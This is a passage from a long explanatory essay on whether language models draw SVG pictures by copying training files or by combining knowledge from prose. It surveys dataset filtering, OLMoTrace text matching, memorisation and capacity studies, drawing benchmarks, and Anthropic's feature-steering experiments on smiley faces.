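One of the largest open collections of code is The Stack, which the BigCode research project gathered from public GitHub repositories. According to *The Stack* (2022), the files with permissive licences came to 3.1 terabytes. Rodriguez, Puri and colleagues (2023), in *StarVector*, extracted SVG files from the collection to build SVG-Stack, a dataset with 2.1 million files for training and about 114,000 for validation and testing. The Stack must have held more SVG files than that, because they removed duplicates, drawings that came out completely white and files of more than 8,192 tokens.

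These are everyday website graphics, such as icons, logos and diagrams. The files average 1,822 tokens but vary widely in length, with a standard deviation of 1,808. The researchers used two image-captioning models to describe the rendered pictures. The captions make the set searchable by subject, which would help anyone test the same-subject claim.

A file in The Stack isn't necessarily in any model's training data. The same project trained StarCoder, a code-writing model, on only 86 of the collection's 358 languages and file types, and SVG isn't among those listed in *StarCoder* (2023). *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) lists SVG among the formats excluded from the successor's training data, along with subtitles and instructions for machine tools.

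Some drawings probably got into the training data anyway, inside web pages or JavaScript programs, but other filters would have limited their number. StarCoder 2's developers dropped files of almost any kind if fewer than a quarter of the characters were letters, and long SVG paths consist largely of digits. They kept a web page only if visible text made up at least 20% of its code, which would exclude a page that was mostly one large drawing. So these two models were probably trained on far fewer SVGs than the number on GitHub would suggest. Other developers make different choices, and Rodriguez and colleagues believe that Meta's CodeLlama, for example, was trained on SVG files.

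Public code also contains a lot of repetition. Removing near-duplicates shrank The Stack from 3.1 terabytes to 1.4. StarCoder's developers removed them by breaking each file into overlapping runs of five tokens and counting two files as duplicates if about 70% or more of the different runs in the pair appeared in both. If two files have 100 different runs each and share 80, they have 120 different runs between them. Only 67% of those are shared, so both files stay. Two copies of a logo saved at different sizes would share even fewer runs, because nearly all the coordinates would differ, so a corpus cleaned this way can still contain the same drawing many times.

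### How OLMoTrace finds matching text

In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released a tool that searches the entire training corpus of its OLMo models. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it works. For OLMo 2 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters (individual weights), the corpus has 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including the examples from post-training. The search has five steps:

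1. The program cuts the model's answer into tokens and finds every stretch that occurs word for word in the corpus. It keeps only the longest version of each match. A stretch can't continue past a full stop or a line break, or begin or end in the middle of a word.
2. It ranks the stretches by rarity and keeps about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. For each remaining stretch, it retrieves up to ten documents, chosen at random if there are more.
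4. It merges stretches that overlap, and extracts that come from the same document.
5. It sorts the documents by how well their words fit the prompt and the answer taken together.

To measure rarity in step 2, the program multiplies the frequencies of the individual tokens. For a stretch of three tokens that each make up 1% of the corpus, the product is one in a million. For a stretch of two tokens that each make up 0.001%, it is one in ten billion, so the shorter stretch ranks as rarer.

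The first three steps take about four and a half seconds because the developers built an index in advance. It lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there, so all occurrences of a phrase are next to each other. Looking up a phrase is like finding a word in a dictionary by repeatedly halving the pages that are left, and 4.6 trillion entries need about 42 halvings. If the whole phrase isn't there, the longest match for its beginning must be in one of the two entries on either side of where the phrase would be.

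Line 2 of the eight-line bicycle shows how this would work on a drawing:

```
<circle cx="50" cy="110" r="30" fill="none" stroke="black"/>
```

If a file in the corpus had the same circle, the tool could highlight the whole line. But the match would stop at the line break, even if the file went on to draw the same bicycle. Many SVG files also contain decimals such as 12.5, and the rule about full stops would probably end a match at every decimal point. A copied drawing would therefore show up as dozens of short matches, and the user would have to notice that the same document kept appearing beside those matches. If the lines were common, the random choice in step 3 might leave that document out.

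### What a match proves

Even a long match can have more than one explanation. Liu and colleagues give the example of a competition mathematics problem that OLMo 2 solved. One step of its calculation, showing that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, appears word for word in the post-training data. The model may have recalled that line, but a model that worked out the step correctly in standard notation would have written the same thing.

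Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output. Ai2, the institute that released Olmo 3, was less careful when it announced the model. In a passage Willison quoted, it promised that users could see "not only what the model is doing, but why". Matching text can't show why a model gave an answer; someone would have to retrain the model without the document and see whether the answer changed. There are ways to estimate the effect without retraining, but they require too much computation for a corpus of trillions of tokens. On a help page, Ai2 claims only that the highlighted passages are likely to be worth a closer look.

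A search can also miss the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. The tool did better than a rival method, HST, on snippets of seven tokens. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, its score for ranking the true source near the top was about 30 to 45 percentage points lower than HST's. Each new name broke the match, and the remaining pieces were so short that many documents contained them. Changed coordinates would cause the same problem in an SVG drawing, leaving little to match except short strings such as `fill="none"`.

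Nobody seems to have published an OLMoTrace search of a generated SVG, although anyone could have run one since 2025. In March 2025, Willison published a pelican on a bicycle drawn by a compressed version of OLMo 2 32B, one of the models OLMoTrace covers. The file opens with the standard SVG declaration, which would match a huge number of documents. The next lines are a comment reading "Pelican" and a path that wobbles along a height of 100 units to the right-hand edge of the canvas. Every coordinate in the path is a multiple of ten. The path doesn't look like a designer's work exported from a drawing program, which would normally contain some untidy decimals, but ruling out a source would take a search.

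Researchers have traced prose more systematically. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the tool to OLMo 2's answers to moral questions in several languages and found little word-for-word overlap with the training data in any of them. Of the matching tokens, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% in its final decision. A trace of a drawing could similarly find many matches in the tags and colours but hardly any in the coordinates, which determine what the picture shows.

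### Counting new strings in drawing code

There is one direct test of copying in drawing code, but it is from 2023 and concerns TikZ, a higher-level drawing language that scientists use for figures. In *AutomaTikZ*, Belouadi, Lauscher and Eger (2023) collected about 120,000 TikZ drawings with captions and fine-tuned versions of Meta's LLaMA model on them. They held back 1,000 drawings made by people after LLaMA's training had begun, and had the models draw from the captions. GPT-4 and Claude 2 did the same task without fine-tuning.

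The researchers then measured what proportion of the n-grams (runs of *n* tokens) in each model's code never occurred in the training data. They did the same for the drawings by people.

| Length of run | Result |
|---|---|
| Under 4 tokens | The models' code was less novel than people's |
| Over 6 tokens | The models' code was more novel than people's |
| Over 8 tokens | More than 80% of the models' runs were new |

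The models stuck to familiar short commands but reused long passages less than people did. The second finding is plausible, since many scientists make a new figure by editing an old one. Belouadi and colleagues concluded that the models had few problems with memorisation.

This is good evidence that the models weren't pasting in whole passages, but much weaker evidence that they weren't adapting them. Suppose a model copied a drawing but changed 17% of the tokens, about one in six, at random. A run of nine tokens would stay unchanged with a probability of 0.83⁹ ≈ 0.19, so about 81% of such runs would be new, provided the altered ones didn't happen to match something else. Drawing code contains so many numbers that adjusting the coordinates alone could change one token in six.

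The results show even less about GPT-4 and Claude 2. Their training data is secret, so the researchers can't have compared the code these models wrote with all of it. LLaMA's pretraining corpus also contained the source files of scientific papers, and a search limited to the 120,000 drawings would miss anything copied from those files.

The same analysis did find that GPT-4 and Claude 2 copied from the prompt. They tended to write words from the caption into the picture, and sometimes apparently the whole caption. More than 10% of the caption's words appeared in their drawings, compared with about 6.5% for the best fine-tuned models. This raised their CLIP scores, because CLIP responds to written words in an image, but human judges were less impressed. This kind of copying has nothing to do with memorised training data, but anyone who looked only at the CLIP scores would have mistaken some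 pictures of text for good drawings.

### Books that models know by heart

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download on 200 books, in more than 3,000 experiments. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. When the researchers prompted it with only the first few words, it could produce almost the entire book verbatim.

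So OpenAI's statement that "models do not store copies" is false in general, though it may be true of OpenAI's own models. The novel has more than 75,000 words, or very roughly 100,000 tokens, which is about as much text as 55 average SVG-Stack files. A model that can store the novel can certainly store an icon.

Repetition probably explains much of the difference in how well models recall different books. Training on a passage once makes it only slightly more probable, and training on trillions of other tokens can weaken that effect. People copy and quote famous novels all over the internet, so a model trains on the same passages many times, and they become more probable each time. To limit memorisation, StarCoder's developers included only the equivalent of one gigabyte each of JSON and YAML, two formats for storing data. They wanted the model to learn the formats without wasting training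 on memorising the contents.

A few copies of a test question in the training data may hardly change a model's score. For the paper on The Stack, researchers trained models with 350 million parameters to write Python. They later discovered that some of their training sets included about 300 files with questions from HumanEval, a programming test they were using to grade the models. They removed the files from two of the sets and trained again. The share of problems that a model solved at least once in 100 attempts fell from 37.0% to 36.0% with one set and rose from 44.0% to 45.5% with the other. The researchers suggested that the scores changed little because there were few contaminated files and models this small are unlikely to memorise their training data.

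Removing near-duplicates had a much larger effect, raising the first of those scores from 27.2% to 37.0% even though the model had less material to learn from. If these models had mainly recited their training data, removing the repeats should have lowered their scores. The result may not apply to models hundreds of times larger, which can memorise more, but it makes it less likely that a handful of pelicans in forum posts would influence a model's drawings much.

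Company logos and icons from popular sets are the SVG files most like *Harry Potter*, because thousands of websites embed the same file, often without changing a digit. To test whether a model has memorized one, researchers can give it the first few coordinates of a path and see whether it supplies the rest. Coordinates are better for this than prose because a model can't guess them from general knowledge. A three-digit number has 1,000 possible values, so the chance of getting ten in a row right by luck is one in 10³⁰. A model that had only learned what the logo looks like could do better than luck, but it would still have to choose where to start the outline, what scale to use and how to divide the shape into curves, so its numbers would almost certainly be different.

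If a model passed that test, the near-copy claim would be true of that logo. There is no such test for a pelican on a bicycle, because it has no standard version that a model could have memorised.

### How much fits in the weights

Another way to assess the copying view is to measure how much a model can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random data, which has no patterns to learn, so a model can only get better at predicting it by memorising it. As the researchers increased the amount of data, the total that a model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Models trained on ordinary text memorised until they were full, then began to generalise and stored less about individual examples.

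At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters can memorise

8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits = 3.6 gigabytes.

Suppose its corpus has 15 trillion tokens, about two and a half times as many as Olmo 3's, at 4 bytes each. That comes to 60 terabytes, almost 17,000 times too much.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because text compresses well and the model doesn't need to store it letter by letter. The capacity figure is also uncertain. Morris and colleagues' largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, so applying their figure to a model with 8 billion is an extrapolation. A similar experiment in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), in which small models had to memorise random labels, gave only about 0.78 bits per parameter. The maximum values in that experiment are the amounts its models actually stored, and other models of the same type might store more. The size of the weights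 gives a safe upper limit. At 16 bits each, a common format, 8 billion weights take up 16 gigabytes, and no training method can store more information in them than that.

| Capacity per parameter | Total capacity | Corpus as plain text (60 TB) | Corpus compressed tenfold (6 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 bits | 0.78 GB | 77,000 times too big | 7,700 times too big |
| 3.6 bits | 3.6 GB | 17,000 times too big | 1,700 times too big |
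| 16 bits (the whole file) | 16 GB | 3,750 times too big | 375 times too big |

On any of these assumptions, the model can't be a compressed archive of all its training data. It must discard almost all the detail and keep what helps it predict the most text. General patterns help because they apply to many files. A particular file can also be worth keeping if it appears often enough.

The drawings alone would take much less space. The training files in SVG-Stack contain about 3.8 billion tokens, or 15 gigabytes at 4 bytes per token. If they compressed fivefold, all 2.1 million files would fit into 3 gigabytes. Storing them would leave the model almost no capacity for English, so this isn't a realistic picture of training. But because the files could fit, the popular argument that a model is too small to hold its training data doesn't settle the question for SVG.

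It is even less conclusive for a single file. If a logo's path contains 300 digits, those digits hold at most about 1,000 bits, or 3.3 bits each. At 3.6 bits per parameter, storing them would take the capacity of about 280 of the model's 8 billion parameters.

### The same layout with different numbers

A model could also copy a drawing's layout and change nearly all its numbers, for example by enlarging the eight-line bicycle. OLMoTrace would find at most short fragments of the original, even though the wheels would still be three and a third radii apart and the rider's knee would bend at the same angle.

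Finding a copy like this requires comparing pictures. That's practical for a collection the size of SVG-Stack, because Rodriguez and colleagues already rendered the files to find the blank ones. Drawings inside web pages and programs would take more work, because someone would first have to extract them.

Comparing the images pixel by pixel would be a poor method, because a small shift changes many pixels. It can also produce misleading rankings. In one of Rodriguez and colleagues' examples, a planet drawing that kept the original's colour gradient had a higher pixel error than a rival version (0.009 against 0.0012). They prefer DinoScore, which uses an image-recognition model to compare the general appearance of two pictures. A search could use a measure like this to find the most similar drawings for a person to examine.

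That person would still have to decide whether a resemblance came from copying. Two drawings of bicycles look alike because they show the same kind of object, and a fish in a pelican's basket is too obvious an idea to count for much. Matches in details that the subject leaves open, such as the exact curve of a scarf or the number of spokes, would be better evidence. A shared mistake would be the best evidence, which is why some mapmakers have added streets that don't exist to catch anyone copying their maps.

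## How knowledge learned from words reaches a drawing

A search for copies can only trace a drawing to another drawing, but a training corpus also contains a great deal of prose about what things look like. According to the *parts claim*, this prose can't make up for a missing SVG. The opposing view is that a model can learn from prose that a bicycle has two equal wheels joined by a frame, learn from unrelated code how to place two equal circles, and combine this knowledge to draw a bicycle.

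### From a sentence to coordinates

Suppose a model has learned from prose that a bicycle's wheels are the same size and stand on the same ground. The same size means the same radius, `r`. Heights count downwards, so a circle's lowest point is at `cy` + `r`, and two wheels on the same ground need

rear `cy` + rear `r` = front `cy` + front `r`.

As the radii are equal, the two values of `cy` must be equal too. Prose can also supply the distance between the hubs. On a typical bicycle, the wheels are about 70 centimetres across and the hubs about a metre apart, which is 100/35 ≈ 2.9 radii. With a radius of 30, that makes 86 units, so a rear hub at 50 needs a front hub at 136. (The eight-line bicycle has it at 150, which is rather long for a real one.)

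On an ordinary bicycle, copying the wheel heights from another drawing would give the same result as using the rule that both wheels touch the ground. The results differ for a penny-farthing, a Victorian bicycle with a huge front wheel and a tiny rear one. If a model gave both wheels the same `cy`, the rear wheel would hang in the air. If it used the rule, with the ground at 140, a front wheel of radius 60 would have its hub at 140 − 60 = 80, and a rear wheel of radius 20 at 140 − 20 = 120.

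Suppose the model has also read that the small wheel follows close behind the large one. The hubs are already 40 units apart vertically. If they are 75 apart horizontally, the distance between them is √(75² + 40²) = 85. The radii add up to 80, which leaves a gap of 5 between the wheels:

```
<circle cx="120" cy="80" r="60" fill="none" stroke="black"/>
<circle cx="45" cy="120" r="20" fill="none" stroke="black"/>
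```

Everything specific to penny-farthings here could have come from prose, and the rule for resting a circle on a line could have come from any program that draws a ball on a floor. So a model could in principle draw an object it has only read about, but it takes experiments to find out whether models do this.

### When the prompt supplies the layout

The penny-farthing example has two steps: deciding where the shapes should go, and writing code that puts them there. Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke (2026) tested the steps separately in *Autoregressive Mosaics*, using eight open-weight models with 8 to 34 billion parameters, trained on text and code but not on images. The researchers defined six drawing commands instead of using SVG, because models have seen so much SVG in training that a good drawing might come from memory. The models used these commands to write short programs that coloured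 in a grid of 24 by 24 squares.

In the translation task, the prompt gave the position, size and colour of every shape but never named the subject. For example, it might ask for a red circle of a certain radius at a certain row and column instead of a red sun. Each shape's score was the area shared by the requested and drawn versions divided by the total area they covered. A square ten units wide drawn one unit too far to the right would score 0.82, because the two versions share 90 square units and cover 110. The models' average scores ranged from 0.929 to 0.995, so even fairly small models can turn an exact description into drawing code almost perfectly, at least for simple shapes.

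In the layout task, the prompt named something to draw, such as a flag, an everyday object or a small scene, and left the arrangement to the model. Two vision models marked the results from 0 to 5. The first judge's average scores ranged from 3.57 for GLM-4 32B to 1.75 for CodeLlama 34B, which had scored 0.984 in translation. CodeLlama could place shapes where it was told to, but it was bad at deciding where they should go. Its specialisation in code can't be the whole explanation, because two coding models from the Qwen family came second and third.

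The second judge was nearly a point more generous but ranked the eight models in the same order. The judges agreed only moderately about individual pictures, so the ranking is more reliable than any single score.

All eight models got better layout marks in SVG than in Nedungadi and colleagues' own six-command format. The researchers think this supports their concern about memorised drawings. But SVG also has ovals and smooth curves, which the six commands lack, and these may also have helped. Three of the models still averaged above the pass mark of 3 in the researchers' format, which had no example drawings to memorise.

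### What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could draw

An earlier study, *A Vision Check-up for Language Models* (Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024), tested larger models on a much wider range of subjects. The researchers asked two versions of GPT-3.5 and the original GPT-4 to write programs that drew shapes, objects and scenes. The prompts specified the colours and arrangements of the shapes. The objects were the 1,000 most frequent in a collection of labelled photographs, and the scenes came from 1,000 captions of other photographs. The models wrote in four drawing languages, including TikZ but not SVG.

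For each picture, CLIP ranked all the descriptions in the same category by how well they fitted. A random picture would put the right description halfway down the list on average. The models did much better than that on shapes and less well on objects and scenes. But some scenes were impressive for their time, such as a birthday boy with a car-shaped cake and a row of bicycles, properly lined up. Scenes with people, vehicles or the outdoors were the easiest.

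The models had trouble with textures, precise outlines and objects that should touch. They often left out details, or drew only some of the things in a caption. They also struggled with prompts for several shapes in a particular arrangement.

We'd expect roughly this pattern of failures from a model that relied on prose. Writers often mention that a frog is green and has bulging eyes, but they hardly ever describe the exact curve of its jaw. However, if the model were pasting together copied fragments, we'd also expect the fragments to fail to touch, and simple drawing programs rarely contain realistic textures to copy. So the failures fit both explanations.

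The models were also surprisingly bad at drawing digits. If familiar examples were enough, digits should have been easy, because they are everywhere. The models may have struggled because people almost never describe the shape of a 3 in words. It is just a curve, without the named parts of a bicycle, whose sizes and positions writers do mention.

### Better drawings from a vague complaint

Sharma and colleagues then returned each program to the model that had written it, told the model that the program didn't accurately represent the subject, and asked, "How can you do better?" They repeated this up to 20 times, without identifying the fault or showing the model the picture.

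The drawings improved, usually by gaining a few features at a time. After 20 rounds, GPT-3.5 was almost as good as GPT-4. To check whether the improvement came only from having 20 chances, the researchers also had the model draw each subject 20 times from scratch and took the best result. Repeated correction still produced better drawings.

The complaint contained no information about the subject, so the extra detail must have come from what the model already knew. The same was true of the pelicans that improved when a model had more time to think. A bad first drawing therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge to make a better one. The gradual improvement also suggests that the models weren't limited to one stored picture of each subject, although a model could have added stored pieces one by one.

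In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues trained an image-recognition network on about 80,000 of the drawings, blended together to make 1.3 million training images. They then trained only a simple final layer to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The network got 36% right, compared with 4% for one that started with random weights and 56% for one trained on real photographs of places. The drawings therefore had something useful in common with photographs. But a network trained on abstract textures, generated by human-written programs, got 45%. Since a network can learn a lot from pictures that depict nothing, the result is weak evidence that the language models knew what particular objects look like.

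### Van Gogh from memory

Famous paintings suit this kind of test because many people have described them in detail. In *Can LLMs Recreate Van Gogh's Starry Night Using Only SVG?* (2025), Koen van Gilst asked a series of OpenAI models to redraw *The Starry Night*. He compared GPT-3.5's attempt to a surprised emoji with some yellow dots. GPT-4 drew hills and stars. GPT-4o added the moon, a black streak for the cypress and two white swirls, and GPT-4.1 added the town. GPT-5 included all the main elements and made some attempt at the style. In a recent version of van Gilst's *Pelican Art Gallery*, GPT-6 Astra Pro's drawing of *The Scream* comes with a description that mentions a sharply receding bridge and distant walkers.

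Van Gilst writes that the models learned from text and code and weren't trained to draw. He had no way to check this, and it is doubtful for the later models. Somebody has also probably published an SVG of *The Starry Night*, which the models may have seen. The order in which the elements appeared suggests that the models may have drawn on written descriptions of the painting, which would list hills, stars, a moon, a cypress and a village. But these are also the most conspicuous things in the painting.

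### Reading a picture from its code

A model that connects words with shapes in a general way should also be able to describe a drawing from its code. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,085 SVG files in *Can Large Language Models Understand Symbolic Graphics Programs?* GPT-4o looked at the rendered pictures and wrote four multiple-choice questions about each, such as how many wheels an object has or what kind of building it is, and people checked the questions. The models then had to answer from the code alone. Each question had four options, so guessing would get about 25%.

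To test whether the models were just recognising files from their training data, the researchers also moved the drawings slightly, or moved and rotated them. They did this by rewriting the coordinates in the files, so the numbers changed but the picture stayed almost the same.

| Model | All questions | Colour | What it depicts | All questions, moved | All questions, moved and rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
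| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.4% | 89.1% | 50.5% | 67.0% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o | 63.3% | 83.2% | 78.7% | 62.5% | 58.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 58.0% | 81.6% | 37.6% | 57.0% | 54.8% |
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 31.7% | 25.0% | 32.1% | 31.2% | 27.0% |

Most models did best on questions about colour, partly because SVG code states the colours. Most did much worse on questions about what the whole drawing shows. GPT-4o was an exception, but its score is hard to interpret because it wrote the questions.

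Moving a drawing made little difference to the scores, so the models can't have relied on recalling exact strings of coordinates. They may still have recognised some of the files, because the colours, the order of the shapes and their relative positions were nearly unchanged. Rotating a drawing lowered the scores a little more than moving it did.

Qiu and colleagues also counted how often a model gave the same answer for different versions of a drawing, and most models did so more than 80% of the time. However, a model can be consistent without being accurate, since always choosing option A would give a score of 100%. Gemma 1.1 2B was among the most consistent, at 95% for the moved drawings, although its answers were barely better than guesses.

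When the researchers turned handwritten digits into SVG outlines, GPT-4o did no better than chance at naming them, though people could easily read the rendered pictures.

In the study by Sharma and colleagues, too, models often failed to recognise the code of things they could draw. They had to match the code of each drawing, made by a person, to one of five descriptions, so guessing would get 20%. GPT-4 got 23% for objects and 21% for scenes. People find it much easier to recognise a frog than to draw one, but a language model that has to draw a frog starts with the word and can use whatever it has learned about frogs to choose the shapes. A model that starts with the code has to work out from numbers alone which shapes might be eyes and which might be legs.

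Newer models are better at related tasks. *ASCIIEval* tests whether models can recognise ASCII art, pictures made of typed characters. The best commercial models scored above 70% in some categories, and GPT-5 ranked first. Training can also improve the skill. Qiu and colleagues raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from about 47% to 51% by fine-tuning it on 55,000 SVG files paired with descriptions.

### Which kinds of text help

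None of these experiments controlled what the models had read. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), at Meta and the University of Oxford, did so in *Learning to See Before Seeing*. They trained language models from scratch on different mixtures of text, in five sizes from 340 million to 13 billion parameters. They then attached a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into numbers a language model can use. After some training on captioned pictures and questions about them, they tested the models on 16 sets of questions about images. The study therefore measures how well text prepares a model to understand pictures, but does not directly measure drawing.

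Most of the experiments used models with 3 billion parameters, each trained on 30 billion tokens. In one set, the researchers trained 16 models, each on a single kind of text, such as literature, law, food or code. The models that did best on tests of spatial relations, counting and similar skills were trained either on text with a lot of reasoning, including code, mathematics and academic papers, or on text full of visual description, including writing about food and the arts.

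The researchers then used another model to label passages in a large pool of text. The three visual labels covered names of visible things, properties such as colour and shape, and relations such as one thing being above another. The three reasoning labels covered code, mathematics and science. They trained models on mixtures with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a given type. A little visual description helped a lot, but adding more soon made hardly any difference. Reasoning text kept helping until it made up about 75% of the mixture.

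The best mixture had about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description. It averaged 32.7% on the image tests, compared with 30.7% for a mixture with 50% reasoning text and 5% visual description. The difference is small, and Han and colleagues trained each model only once. But they got a similar result in a larger experiment with two 7-billion-parameter models, each trained on a trillion tokens. The model with more reasoning text and less visual description scored 38.6%, and the other scored 37.3%.

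One of their measures used pairs of pictures and captions from Wikipedia, and the language model was given only the captions. For each caption, they found the 20 other captions that the language model represented most similarly. For the matching picture, they found the 20 other pictures that a vision model represented most similarly. If most of the 20 captions closest to a caption about a heron belong to the 20 pictures closest to the heron picture, the two models represent the world in a similar way, although one learned only from text.

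The overlap tended to grow as the share of reasoning text rose to 75%, then fell when the corpus was all reasoning text. Han and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on reasoning text learns abstract structure but lacks the vocabulary to connect it to visible things. That would fit the penny-farthing example, where the model needs geometry from one kind of text and facts about old bicycles from another. However, their code category doesn't separate drawing code from other code, so some of the benefit of training on code could have come from drawing code.

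Han and colleagues also asked the models to explain their answers and had another model judge the explanations. As the share of code reasoning rose from 0% to 100%, the proportion of logically sound explanations rose from 4.5% to 9.5%. They present this increase as evidence that reasoning learned from text carries over to pictures, and it may be, but more than nine in ten explanations were still unsound.

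### How researchers find a feature

To see whether words and drawings share anything inside a model, researchers have to look at its internal activity as it processes them. At each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers. A single number rarely stands for one concept, because the model represents more concepts than the list has numbers. Each concept corresponds to a direction, which is a particular combination of many numbers, and several concepts can be active at once.

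A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate them. As *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) sets out, it works in two steps:

*z* = *f*(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁)

*ĥ* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂

Here *h* is the model's list of numbers at some token. The first step converts it into a much longer list, *z*, with one entry per feature. The function *f* typically sets negative values to zero. The second step uses the features to compute *ĥ*, an approximation of the original list. The autoencoder learns the numbers in *W*₁, *W*₂, *b*₁ and *b*₂. Training reduces both the difference between *h* and *ĥ* and a penalty for using many features at once. The penalty forces the autoencoder to represent each *h* with only a few features, which makes each feature more likely to have a recognisable meaning.

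As a toy example of a feature, suppose the model's activity at each token is a list of only two numbers, and the autoencoder has learned the direction (0.6, 0.8) for "eye". If the activity at some token is (3, 4), the autoencoder can describe it as five units of "eye", because 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The autoencoder learns this direction without being given the label "eye". Researchers name the feature after looking at the passages where it is strongest.

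Researchers can also change the model's activity directly, which they call steering. Adding two more units of "eye" changes the activity to (4.2, 5.6), and the model continues from there. If its output then has more to do with eyes, the feature affects what the model does.

### What makes a circle an eye

Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, applied this method to drawings in *Visual Features Across Modalities*. They had Claude make smiley faces in SVG and ASCII art, removed any comments that identified the parts, and looked at the features of Claude 3.5 Haiku. One feature responded to written descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the `@` signs that served as eyes in the ASCII face, and to the small circles that served as eyes in the SVG one.

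In SVG, the feature responded to a circle only if a larger circle, the outline of the face, came earlier in the code. When the researchers moved the eyes above the rest of the face in the file, the response disappeared. The response also depended on the colours of the circles and the size of the canvas. So the model was using the circle's surroundings to identify what it represented, but could use only the code that came earlier in the file.

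The researchers found features for several body parts in a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it processed a more complicated drawing of a dog. The mouth feature normally responded most strongly to the curve of the dog's jowl. After the researchers moved the curves for the mouth and tail to other places in the file, it responded most strongly to the dog's collar, a red rectangle with rounded corners. They compare such mistakes to the way people see faces in clouds. A model might confuse a collar with a mouth if it interprets shapes by their form and context, but not if it had simply memorized the file.

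The dog was also drawn by a model, so the researchers tried a drawing by a person and got similar results. At first no nose feature responded to the nose, because its circle came before the eyes in the file. One did respond when they moved the circle after the eyes. In an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle, features for wheels, feet, a tail and eyes responded to the right parts of the code, and one for soft or fluffy texture responded to the wings.

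### Turning a smile into a frown

The features a model uses to recognise a mouth might not affect how it draws one. To test this, Tarng and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the code of a yellow smiley face, again without labels, and asked for a simple SVG in a similar style. Without steering, the model drew almost the same face with the smile slightly lower.

They then looked for features that responded to concepts such as "smile" or "cat" in ordinary sentences, and changed their strength while the model drew. Turning a smile feature down far enough produced a frown, and stopping halfway produced a straight mouth. Turning up a cat feature gave the face ears, whiskers and a muzzle, and turning up a wrinkles feature added wrinkles. The drawings kept the bold colours and round shapes of the original.

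The smile shows how a word can affect coordinates. The original mouth is a curve from (30, 60) to (70, 60), with a control point at (50, 80) that pulls its middle down. The middle of this kind of curve is at

¼ × 60 + ½ × 80 + ¼ × 60 = 70,

which is 10 units below the corners of the mouth. If the control point's height changes from 80 to 60, the mouth becomes straight. At 40, the middle rises to 50 and the face frowns. (These numbers are only an illustration, since the model could have changed the rest of the curve too.) The researchers found the smile feature by using sentences, yet changing its strength turned the mouth upside down in the drawing. This is the most direct evidence so far that something a model uses for words also influences the geometry.

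The experiment is also preliminary. Anthropic asks readers to treat the report like a colleague's account of experiments at a lab meeting. The report gives a handful of examples and no count of how often steering failed. Features that made the model more likely to write a particular word, such as "smile", worked better for steering than features that mainly responded to the concept. The model was also given an example face, so the experiment shows that features can alter a drawing, which is easier than composing one from nothing.

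### Does the model plan the picture?

Tarng and colleagues left open whether a model pictures a scene and plans it before drawing. Nedungadi and colleagues partly answered this in 2026 with probes, small programs used to look for a particular piece of information in a model's activity. Before the model wrote any code, the probes could detect only the rough layout that the prompt implied. As the model wrote, its activity tracked the shapes it had drawn so far. This looks more like building a picture step by step than carrying out a finished plan. It is also weak evidence that the model does not start with a complete stored picture, although the probes might have missed the details of one.

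Another Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, uses a different method to estimate which words Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity at a given moment makes it more likely to write, then or later. When the model was counting to five, the method identified "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. It also showed that the model had recognised an image of a face. The method could help researchers trace how a model gets from a request for a drawing to the coordinates, because it can show which concepts are active before the model has written anything about them.

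### Words, labels and photographs

A serious objection to treating the results of Tarng and colleagues as evidence of drawing from words is that Claude's training data almost certainly contained plenty of SVG and ASCII art, including faces. Designers often label the parts of their files with names like "left-eye", and web pages put captions next to pictures. A model could have learned from these labelled drawings that small circles inside a big one go with the word "eye". The researchers removed the labels from their test drawings, but this doesn't rule out that explanation, because the labels were still in the training data.

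If the eye feature arose that way, the model shares knowledge between formats, but it did not necessarily learn from prose alone what an eye should look like in SVG. The same is true of whiskers and wrinkles, which must have appeared in many cartoons. So these results are compatible with the *parts claim*.

Sharing still matters because it lets knowledge from prose influence a drawing. If the model uses the same feature for eyes in a sentence and in an SVG file, what it learns about eyes in one format can affect the other. The copying view explains this less easily than it explains a good drawing alone, since a stored smiley file would have no connection to English sentences about smiling.

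The experiments with invented drawing commands and older models avoid part of the objection. Nedungadi and colleagues used their own format, and Sharma and colleagues used four languages other than SVG, but neither group could rule out that the models had learned their layouts from SVG files and translated them. In both studies, "text" also includes code, as Sharma and colleagues point out in a footnote. To show that prose is enough, researchers would need a subject that appears in the corpus only in prose, or a model trained on a corpus without code.

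Most of today's leading models train on images as well as text. *VISTA-Bench* (2026), for instance, tests GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on questions presented as pictures. Models like these may know what a pelican looks like from thousands of photographs, so their drawings can't show how much they learned from words. The Claude models in Anthropic's experiments also accept images, and photographs of faces may have helped form the eye feature. But a photograph contains no shapes or coordinates to copy into an SVG file, so a good drawing of a bird that a model had seen only in photographs would still count against the *parts claim*.

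## A model whose training data contained no code

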